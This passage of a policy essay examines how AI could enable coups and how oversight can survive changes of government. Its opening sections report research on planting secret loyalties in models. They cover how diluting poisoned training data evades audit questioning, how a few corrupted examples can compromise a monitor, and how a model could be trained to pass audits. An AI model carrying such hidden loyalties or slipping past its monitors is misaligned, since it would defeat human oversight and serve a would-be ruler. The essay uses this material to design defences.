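| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | Average across tools | 22.2% of runs |
| Lamerton and Roger | No knowledge of whom the model served | 0% of answers |
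| Lamerton and Roger | The politician's name | 0% to 17% of answers |

The last row is more encouraging than it looks, because one revealing answer is enough to start an investigation. When auditors knew the name, direct questioning revealed the loyalty in three to five of every 30 answers from the three main models. The list of people most likely to benefit from a coup is also fairly short: the head of state, a few ministers and generals, and the company's own executives. An auditor can test for each of them and compare the results with those for similar people who have no connection to the project. However, when Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a much larger body of harmless training data, direct questioning revealed the loyalty in at most one answer in 30.

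Screening the training data worked better. The researchers asked another AI model to rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. When about 3% was harmful, three got the highest rating, and one of those was harmful. A random hundred would contain about 12 harmful conversations in the first case and three in the second, so the screening probably missed more than half of them, but it found evidence each time. A more careful attacker could write data that looks innocent.

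The auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might also help, although they did worse in those tests than the best questioning tools. But an insider could compromise the monitoring system along with the model. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a finding that 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in such a system.

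*Secretly loyal AIs* notes that an audit can also fail if someone keeps the auditors out. Forethought recommends giving auditors the model, the training data, and the code with its full history of changes. It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and storing it in several places, so that anyone can later check whether the weights have been altered. Davidson would keep the auditors' tests from the team that shapes a model's character, because that team could otherwise train the model to pass them.

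Audits and intelligence sharing protect against some plotters better than others. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where developers and security agencies share intelligence on threats. That would help against a foreign spy or a disloyal employee, but in a self-coup the leader already controls the department. An audit would also find nothing hidden if a president openly demanded obedient systems.

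### Sharing access among institutions

If the danger is that a few people have far better AI than everyone else, an obvious remedy is to give more people access to it. Forethought would share most capabilities with the public and the more dangerous ones with auditors, government testing institutes, and legislators from all major parties. Advice on political strategy can go to almost anyone, while hacking tools should go first to the people who defend important systems. Weapons design should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it.

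Sharing access to an AI system protects against a coup but makes the system less secure, because each extra user could leak or misuse it. Equal access can also hide unequal power, since a parliamentary committee with an ordinary account can do far less than a minister who can run a million copies. The committee therefore needs its own share of compute. If all the accounts run through one company, a plotter can switch them off at the start of a coup. Legislators and courts would be safer with systems from two suppliers, at least one of them running on machines that the executive doesn't control.

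### Limits on what one official can order

Forethought proposes two ways to stop one person from commanding an automated army. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, so a general would still have to persuade subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of machines could need approval from several officials before acting together, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The machines would also have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

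Splitting command into small units is not enough. If ten officers each control a tenth of the machines, Davidson's 10% example implies that one disloyal officer might seize power while the other nine wait for instructions. The others need standing orders to protect the legislature and the courts, or at least to refuse to recognise a new commander.

Joint approval offers less protection if the approvers tend to give in together. If three officials must approve an order and each has a 20% chance of giving in to an illegal one, the chance that all three give in is 0.8%, provided that they decide independently. If one leader appointed all three and they tend to give in together, it could be close to 20%. The approvers should therefore owe their jobs to different institutions. Vetoes and off-switches also bring back the always/never dilemma, because anyone with a veto can block a lawful order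 to resist a coup, and plotters who capture the off-switch can disable the forces defending the government.

### One project or several

In the United States, a congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could mean merging the leading companies' work into one national effort. A single project would be easier to guard, and without domestic competitors it could slow down for safety. But security against foreign theft doesn't restrain the people who run the project, so the project would also need a plan against insiders, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*.

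The argument against a single project is that plotters would have only one target to seize. Forethought adds that no outsider would have the skill to check the project's models, and that the AI systems the project used to check them might share any secret loyalty the models had. The army and government would also depend on one supplier, so one hidden flaw could affect all the AI systems they use.

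Davidson takes a position between the two. Companies currently face so few limits that a carefully designed central project could be safer than the present arrangement, but several well-regulated projects would be safer still. Two projects might give most of the benefit. Each company could audit the other's models, and an army could let one company's system run a robot while the other's could shut it down.

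Having several American AI companies helps more against a chief executive who is plotting to seize power than against a president. A chief executive who corrupts one of three companies still faces two others with similar systems, whereas a president can use the same laws and police against all three. The government quickly applied export controls to one company in June 2026, and nothing suggests that applying them to three would have been much harder. Since a self-coup is the more plausible danger in the United States, having several companies solves less of the problem than it first appears to.

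Foreign ownership might help a little more. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, private companies would build advanced AI within a framework set by government, and people around the world could buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would give other governments a reason to protest if a new ruler seized a company, and the prospect of losing foreign money and suppliers might deter some leaders from seizing one. But expropriation is still a serious weakness of the model in a coup, because a ruler who has just overthrown the constitution can cancel or ignore the shareholders' legal claims and keep the data centres.

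A foreign veto would be a stronger check. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against others without each other's consent. A similar agreement about AI would be easier to enforce if the foreign partner held part of the key to the weights.

On balance, two or three regulated projects that audit one another look safer against a coup than one central project. Other risks, such as a race in which every company cuts corners, could still justify a central project. That project needs to start with foreign partners and overseers from more than one branch of government, because its leaders will have little reason to accept them later.

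### The sceptics' case

Models may refuse to help someone seize power, since developers already train them to turn down harmful requests. A well-trained model might even be more reliable than a frightened conscript. But copies of a model share the same judgement, so an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of the others, while a general giving an illegal order has to persuade human officers one at a time.

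Another objection is that armies adopt technology slowly and check it carefully. Davidson told AXRP that an automated army would consist of hundreds of specialised systems, so a company's general-purpose model would have to design hidden control into all of them. Military contractors would review the designs, and armies already look for foreign tampering. If someone keeps a copy of a secretly loyal model's weights, a better test five years later could also expose the plot. Davidson thinks these obstacles might make a company-led coup impossible, but they matter less for a president, who can demand obedience openly.

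Filan also argued that a model that can hide its loyalty to an executive could be hiding aims of its own, so an executive plotting a coup might end up handing power to the model. Davidson replied that a company might have private tests it trusts, but accepted that a company worried about hidden aims would be slower to put its systems into the army, where a coup would need them.

The broadest objection is that armies, courts and ministries will still need people for years. This is a good argument for most of the state, and the main reason to think an AI-enabled coup is not imminent. It is much weaker inside the AI companies, where an attempt to give an AI a secret loyalty would begin. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.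 About 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time. Automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most about one in a million of all records.

People at these companies still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but those people are chief executives, chief scientists and members of a few senior committees. Forethought considers senior executives the most likely to plant a secret loyalty.

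## Keeping safety oversight working when the government changes

Audits, shared access and joint approval depend on people outside an AI company keeping their authority and skills after an election. Lawful handovers are the most common test of this. Oversight can weaken legally when a new president revokes an order or leaves a post empty, while companies keep building more capable models.

### The American institute since 2023

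Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Biden's administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress never passed a law to give the institute powers or make it permanent.

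Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term, as the Republican platform had promised. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left within weeks. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre would stay within NIST and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign models and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

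Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the fact that the institute had kept its core mission under a new name. But Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Testing continued, and the centre renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

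In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director, then replaced Burns with Chris Fall within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a different account, by the Washington Post, that the White House forced Burns out after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon.

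On 2 June Trump signed a new executive order on advanced AI. It asks developers to submit models for voluntary review and directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

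Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), probably because of an order from September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order required every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

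In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

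### What the election changed

Only some of this followed from the change of government. The same president was in office throughout 2025 and 2026, so the later events need another explanation.

| Part of oversight | January to June 2025, after the change of president | April to November 2026, under the same president |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report tests | Ended on the first day | Replaced in part by voluntary review |
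| Testing agreements | Continued | Renegotiated and extended to three more companies |
| Public reports | Allowed to continue | Halted |
| Leadership | First director left | Two directors left within about three months |
| Chain of command | Stayed within NIST | Moved informally towards the White House |

The public reports are the clearest case. The centre published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another on 1 May 2026, more than 15 months after Trump took office. The new government had therefore allowed publication for most of its time in power. Publication stopped because of a dispute within the government about who should review models and how secret the reviews should be. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes rivalry among senior officials that June, including a clash between the national cyber director and the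 treasury secretary, at a time when two of the president's main AI advisers had left or were about to leave.

The election still mattered indirectly. It removed the officials who had created the institute and brought in an administration that distrusted AI regulation, then changed its mind about how much testing it wanted. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's contradictory impulses, its cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests. One case can't show whether a different president would have avoided these quarrels or had them anyway once models became good at hacking. It does show that an overseer that depends on the executive's goodwill can lose its independence even between elections.

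The move could also help. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. But it would also make it easier for an official to soften an awkward finding, and outsiders can't check whether that has happened while the findings stay secret. The government has been slow to publish its rules as well. Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the August deadline, but on the day they were due to brief companies on it, the White House would not say whether the public would ever see it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

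### South Korea and Britain

South Korea opened its AI safety institute on 27 November 2024. Six days later President Yoon declared martial law and a decree banned all activity by the National Assembly. He lifted martial law after about six hours. The assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December. The next day it impeached the acting president too. The law took effect in January 2026, after voters had put the opposition in power.

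Legislators had merged 19 separate bills into the Act, and the responsible committee approved it a week before martial law, so the crisis didn't produce the law. It still passed afterward because both main parties wanted it and the assembly never stopped working. Had Yoon's self-coup succeeded, there might have been no assembly to vote on it. The Act gives the safety institute a basis in statute, which the American one lacks. But the law is mild: the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Parties may find it easier to agree on a law that costs companies little, so South Korea's experience is weaker evidence about whether a strict one would have passed.

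Britain's AI Safety Institute went through an ordinary change of government. The Conservatives created it in 2023, and Labour won the election of July 2024. The new government shelved its predecessor's plans for £1.3 billion of public computing, and in February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The institute stayed in the same department, kept most of its senior staff and continued to test models.

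Britain kept its institute working through a change of government without a statute, so legislation isn't the only thing that can protect an overseer. It probably helped that British civil servants stay in their jobs when the government changes, whereas an incoming US president has about 4,000 posts to fill. It probably also helped that both main British parties treated the institute as a national achievement, so neither gained much by attacking it. But because no statute protects the institute, a government that lost interest could easily close it.

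### How turnover affects public services

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, used mayoral elections in Brazil to measure how a change of party affects other public services. They compared towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost with towns where it narrowly won, because these two groups should be alike in everything except who governs. Comparing all towns that changed party with all those that didn't would mislead, because voters tend to throw out mayors whose services are already bad.

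When a new party took office, it brought new staff at every level. In schools run by the town, the share of head teachers new to the job rose by about 28 percentage points. Pupils' test scores were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Schools in the same towns but outside the mayor's control showed no such effect, so a local recession or some other shared problem is unlikely to explain the fall.

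The decline can begin before the new government arrives. In *Turnover*, Toral (2024) found that defeated Brazilian mayors dismissed temporary workers and hired permanent ones in their last months, while clinics provided less care. In the United States, almost eleven weeks pass between a presidential election and the inauguration. The legal dispute over the 2000 election took up about half of the usual preparation time, and the 9/11 Commission found that this slowed the appointment of senior officials.

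A change of leadership can also improve government. Marx, Pons and Rollet (2022) made the same kind of comparison in *Electoral Turnovers*, using national elections around the world since 1945. Countries where the challenger narrowly won went on to have stronger economies and less perceived corruption than countries where the incumbent narrowly held on. The economists think new leaders work harder because they have a reputation to build.

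The two findings can both be true if new leaders choose better policies but new staff carry them out worse, at least for a while. The Brazilian towns are the closer comparison for AI oversight, because the harm there came from replacing people who knew the work. The drop of a few percentile points there is an average over thousands of pupils and many schools, whereas a country has one AI testing centre, with a small budget and few specialists, and a company may release an important model in the month when nobody is running the centre. No one has yet measured how a change of government affects AI oversight.

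A practical response is to let politicians replace the head of a testing centre without replacing the people who run the tests. The centre also needs a named deputy who can take over immediately, a written record of which models it is testing and what it has promised each company, and staff who already hold the necessary security clearances. AI companies can keep sending test results to the centre's career staff while the director's post is vacant, so that the new director doesn't find several months of results missing.

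### When a successor learns to pass the review

Written procedures help an organisation survive the loss of experienced staff, but they can also help a successor who wants to abuse it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models this danger mathematically for governments that use AI in their own administration, for example to decide benefit claims or draft regulatory decisions. It does not model the regulation of AI developers.

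Peterson gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional agency, the leader needs many officials to cooperate, as coup plotters do, and some will refuse or talk to journalists. If an AI system built to catch abuse reviews the decisions instead, the leader's staff can submit a draft, see whether it passes, revise it and try again, learning from each answer what the system will allow.

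The model has three stages. First, legislators and earlier governments set the safeguards, which change slowly. Then a government acting in good faith chooses how many decisions to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise that review. Finally, a successor inherits the system and, with some probability, wants to escape democratic control.

Such a successor has two ways to succeed. One is open abuse, which clear rules and good records make harder. The other is what Peterson calls within-form erosion: a series of actions that pass review and may even be legal, but which together weaken the courts, the legislature or the opposition. In the simplest version, the probability that this second route works is

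p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η·x·s)),

where x is the share of decisions that go through the system and s is how standardised the review is, both from 0 to 1. The term μ₀ is the danger that would exist without the system, and η measures how weak the safeguards are. Because x and s are multiplied, a large system with inconsistent review is hard to exploit, and so is a small one with very consistent review. The danger comes from having both.

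The exploitation threshold is the point at which p exceeds the highest probability people will accept. As an invented example, suppose that this limit is one in three, μ₀ is 0.1 and η is 1. A government can then put about 61% of its decisions through the system before crossing the threshold if s is 0.5, but only about 31% if s is 1. Strengthening the safeguards enough to halve η would raise the 31% to about 61%.

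Standardising the review has two opposite effects, so the total risk can fall and then rise. The table uses the same invented values, with x fixed at 0.6 and an assumed probability of 0.5(1 − s)² that open abuse succeeds.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 33% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

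The first rules and records prevent a lot of open abuse. Later ones prevent less because less abuse remains, but each still makes the review more predictable. With these numbers, the total risk is lowest when s is about 0.48. This exact turning point applies only to the example, and in some cases there is none. Peterson proves that, under the model's assumptions, further standardisation can change from protective to harmful at most once.

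Peterson suggests three kinds of safeguard. A government can limit how many versions of an action political leaders may submit, so they can't keep trying until something passes. It can separate the people who review actions from the people who carry them out. And it can give courts and other bodies the means to reverse a harmful action before it has lasting effects. All three take time to build, while automation produces savings quickly. A later government with good intentions may also undo only part of what it inherits, because rebuilding a large system is expensive.

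A good objection to the model is that clearer rules might shrink the grey area a bad-faith leader exploits. Peterson accepts that if the grey area shrinks fast enough, the danger from standardisation can disappear. The model has not been tested against evidence, which is needed to settle which effect is larger. If the model is right, actions that pass review but provoke public dispute should be more common after a change of government in agencies with larger and more standardised AI systems.

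The reasoning applies to AI developers only by analogy. Suppose a law specifies exactly which test a model must pass before release. An official who wants to approve an unsafe model for political reasons could ask the company to adjust the model until it passes, and then point to the certificate. Keeping some test questions secret and changing them often would make this harder. So would letting legislators or outside experts see the failed attempts as well as the final result. Detailed records are useful to overseers in either setting, but a fixed test is risky if the people being checked can take it as often as they like.

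### Ways to make oversight last

Executive orders are quick to write and cancel. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. The main alternatives differ in who can undo them and what they leave unprotected.

| Arrangement | Who can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The next president, in a day | No protection after an election |
| Federal statute | Congress, normally with the president | The executive can neglect it |
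| Fixed term for the director | Depends on the rules for dismissal | Doesn't protect staff or budget |
| State law | The state, or Congress by overriding it | Little access to classified information |
| Outside auditor | The developer, unless a law requires the audit | Usually no power to stop a model |
| Foreign testing institute | The developer or either government | No authority over an American company |

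A statute is harder to repeal because a new president needs Congress to agree. The statute could require the government to keep the testing centre, give the centre a right to examine models before release and oblige it to report to Congress. But a president who dislikes the law can propose a tiny budget or leave the centre without a director. A legal duty to report helps because legislators notice when a report doesn't arrive. Budd could complain about the missing reports in June 2026 because the centre had been publishing them, although no law obliged it to.

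A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. Legal limits on dismissal are uncertain too. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several independent agencies while lawsuits over their dismissal continued. The head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is better protected, with a 15-year term and a removal process that only Congress can start. A small AI testing office within the GAO could keep examining models whatever happened at the Commerce Department, though it could not order a company to stop.

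State laws are a second layer of oversight because a presidential election doesn't change them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further and will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

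These laws protect well against a president who loses interest in AI safety and less well against one who opposes state regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Axios reported in June 2026 that the White House adviser Ryan Baasch had been working to have federal law override them. A single act of Congress could override all three states' laws, so they don't back each other up against federal opposition, just as three data centres with the same American owner don't back each other up when the upheaval is in Washington.

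Outside auditors don't lose their jobs in an election, and they can retain their expertise while a government agency changes directors. But a company can cut off their access by ending a voluntary contract, and an auditor that depends on the company's fees has a reason to be lenient. Laws like Illinois's solve the first problem, but they solve the second only if someone other than the developer chooses the auditor. Governments can also withhold information from auditors. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides when to share the results of classified tests with developers and researchers.

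Foreign institutes have similar strengths. Britain's institute has tested American models before release, both alone and with its American counterpart, and a change of US president doesn't affect its staff. If the American centre stopped work for six months, British testers could continue and share their records with the centre when it resumed. But they can test only while the company cooperates and the US government permits it, and export controls like those of June 2026 could end their access in a day. The British government can change too, although it is unlikely to change in the same month as the American one.

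No single arrangement covers every case. The best combination is probably a short federal statute, state laws as a backup, and at least one foreign institute that already has working access to companies' models. The foreign agreement should be in place before an election, because a company will find it hard to justify giving a foreign government new access to its models during a handover.

### Durability and the right to change policy

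Any measure that protects oversight from a bad government also makes it harder for a good government to fix oversight that works badly. Voters in 2024 chose a candidate whose party had promised to repeal Biden's order, and elections are meant to allow that kind of change. Lutnick argued that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, which had held back innovators. Even people who think he is wrong need a system in which a government that shares his view can act on it. Laws that are hard to repeal are also usually hard to improve, which is a problem because AI changes so quickly that rules from 2023 may be badly out of date by 2027.

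A reasonable compromise is to let an elected government decide how much risk is acceptable, which models need testing and whether companies must wait for the results, but to make it much harder for that government to stop the testing altogether, destroy the records or hide the results from the legislature. These limits support voters' right to choose, because voters can't judge a policy of light regulation if nobody is measuring what the models can do.

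The law could, for example, require a government to give 90 days' notice and publish its reasons before ending a testing programme, with an exception for emergencies that Congress must confirm. It could expire after five years unless legislators renew it, which would make them review it. In the US, Budd's letter suggests that this kind of rule can win support from both parties, since Budd defended the centre's published research while agreeing with the administration's security aims.

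Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and a classified test loses its value if the answers leak. These risks justify restricting the details to a small group, including legislators from both parties, but they don't justify withholding the fact that a model failed. A government could abuse this exception by classifying everything, so someone outside the executive, such as a judge or a congressional committee, needs the power to challenge what it classifies.

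These measures also assume that the new government accepts limits on its power. A notice period, for example, will do little to slow an administration that ignores the courts. This weakness is acceptable in a lawful handover, where most of the danger comes from neglect, inexperience and haste.

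## Deciding whose orders to follow when authority is disputed

When two people claim the same office, both may send an AI project orders that look official. French officers at a nuclear test site in Algeria received conflicting orders during the coup attempt of 1961. An AI company can't always wait for a court to rule, because refusing to act may also help one side. It needs a written procedure that staff can follow even if they can't reach the chief executive.

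### A procedure for conflicting orders

Staff should first authenticate the order by checking that it came from the office named on it. They can call back on a number they already have, or ask for a code that both sides agreed in advance. These numbers and codes have to be kept up to date. When Lyndon Johnson became US president in late 1963, the head of the White House Military Office discovered that nobody had updated the president's authentication codes for six months, according to Sokolski and Tertrais. In France, Charles de Gaulle expected commanders to recognise his voice, but relying on that would be reckless now that software can imitate anyone's voice.

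Lawyers then need to check which law the order relies on and whether that law gives the person who signed it the power to issue it. This takes time and may not produce an answer. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic the export-control letter of 12 June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited two legal provisions. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated access to a running model as an export, and had advised since 2009 that remote use of software doesn't count as one. Lawyers could not have settled on a Friday evening whether the provisions covered such access.

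Any major action should also need the agreement of several people, though this may leave the project unable to act at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five officials can approve an action, each has a 70% chance of being reachable in a crisis, and plotters have a 20% chance of forcing any given official to sign. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that enough officials are reachable | Chance that plotters can force the action |
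|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 26% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.03% |

The number of signatures required should depend on the action. Two might be enough to pause a system, since a needless pause does limited damage. Moving the weights should require at least four, because a mistake would be permanent, while a delay is usually tolerable. The five officials should also work in different places, or plotters could detain them all at one meeting.

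While authority is in dispute, the project should take no irreversible step. Staff should not transfer or delete weights, appoint new administrators or retrain a model to serve a new authority. They can usually obey an order to stop something and challenge it afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models the same day it received a US government letter ordering it to suspend access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The government revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the letter had demanded a copy of the weights, no later decision could have undone the transfer.

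Reversible orders, such as a shutdown, can still do harm. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it withdrew. A coup plotter could also order a shutdown to take AI tools away from the people defending the government, so staff need to ask who would benefit from a pause.

Someone should record each order, who sent it, what staff did and why. Without a record, the next government can't distinguish honest hesitation from sabotage. But a record also gives a new ruler a list of people to punish. The project can reduce this danger by sending a sealed copy to a court or a foreign partner and keeping the names separate from the log.

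### Moscow, August 1991

The Soviet Union had detailed rules about who could give nuclear orders, and in August 1991 those rules helped the people who had detained the president. Nikolai Sokov describes this in a chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's book.

Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, when the KGB cut off his communications at 4:32 pm on 18 August, minutes before the plotters' delegation arrived. The plotters included Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB, and Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister. Gorbachev refused to cooperate and demanded to return to Moscow and face the Soviet parliament, according to the National Security Archive (2011). The officers who carried the president's nuclear briefcase were supposed to obey only him, but they could reach him only through his bodyguards, who worked for the KGB.

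There were three briefcases, one each for the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Normally, only the president's could raise the alert level or authorise a launch. If it stayed out of contact for long enough, the other two gained fuller powers, so that the country could still retaliate if an enemy killed the president. The plotters triggered this safeguard by cutting off Gorbachev's communications.

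On the morning of 19 August 1991, the leaders of the coup against Gorbachev raised the alert level of the Soviet nuclear forces for several hours. Submarines of the Northern Fleet prepared to fire, even those tied up in port. Staff from the separate directorate that kept the warheads loaded them onto aircraft at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the far east. One navigator could not remember this happening before. The aircrews received arming codes and a target in separate envelopes. Gorbachev regained control after about 73 hours.

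Accounts conflict about when the president's briefcase left Foros and who took it. Sokov writes that it stayed there until the evening of 19 August, when officers took it to Moscow, and that someone reportedly erased its contents. Russian Life (2016) reports that Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, left with it the day before. Moiseev's role is also unclear. The Los Angeles Times named him as a supporter of the coup in *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991), then published a correction the next day saying that nobody had established this.

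Experts also disagree about whether the plotters could have launched a missile. Roald Sagdeyev, a leading Soviet space scientist, told the newspaper that the chief of staff could do so by combining the president's codes with the defence minister's. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, argued that taking the president's codes disrupted a complex procedure and made any launch less likely, including a lawful one. But Kramer wrote within weeks of the coup, and the alert is a reason to doubt that the launch system had stopped working. Sokov thinks the plotters could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had registered an attack, but doesn't know whether they could have launched without that warning.

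Most reassuringly, the journalist David Hoffman reports that none of the heads of the rocket forces, air force and navy supported the coup, and that the air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly refused the plotters' orders. By some accounts, the three commanders cut the plotters out of the launch chain. Sokov doubts this, because the order to load the aircraft near Khabarovsk got through despite Shaposhnikov's opposition. That evidence comes from one navigator, but it suggests that the system allowed the plotters to bypass a loyal commander who opposed them.

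The outcome therefore depended heavily on individuals. Gorbachev refused to sign a declaration of emergency, and on 21 August a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The Soviet August Coup still resonates 20 years later* recounts. Later reforms made plotting harder by putting the president's bodyguards and communications under separate agencies, so one official no longer controlled both. But authority would still pass to the military if the president stopped communicating.

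AI projects can avoid this mistake more easily than nuclear states can, because they rarely need to act within minutes. If the chief executive disappears, a deputy should gain the power to pause systems, but not to move a model's weights or change which orders it obeys. The people who run the executives' phones and security should also have no authority over the models.

### How a lawful government can take control

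A government can take over much of an AI company without a coup. It can requisition property, which means taking it for public use, usually with compensation. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers. It is much less clear whether the act could be used to force a company to retrain a model. Outright seizure also has limits. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and about eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to seize them.

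"Soft nationalisation" leaves a company in private hands while officials gain control through contracts, licences, security rules and threats. The US came close to this in June 2026, when officials influenced who could use the best models of two companies, though the government had not bought a share in either. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to provide its Mythos 5 model to "certain trusted partners". The same day, according to Mayer Brown, another developer released new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling the government who the partners were.

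Supporters of this kind of intervention argue that companies can't be the only judges of a danger to national security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the account given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown officials how to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, and the company refused either to fix the weakness or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

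The two sides disagreed less about the underlying power than this suggests. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Those rules would help most if a leader later tried to misuse the power, because staff could check an order against them and see what was missing.

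### The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a company can refuse a government's terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop these limits, and it refused on 26 February. The blogger segyges notes that Hegseth had also threatened to compel the company under a wartime law.

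In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

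The government argued that depending on Anthropic was risky because the company could change a model's weights and safeguards. One of its executives had also questioned how a contractor was using Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. A Pentagon official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. The majority accepted the argument and held that the law requires no bad motive. It did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but reasoned that a supplier that can alter how a product works can also deny its use.

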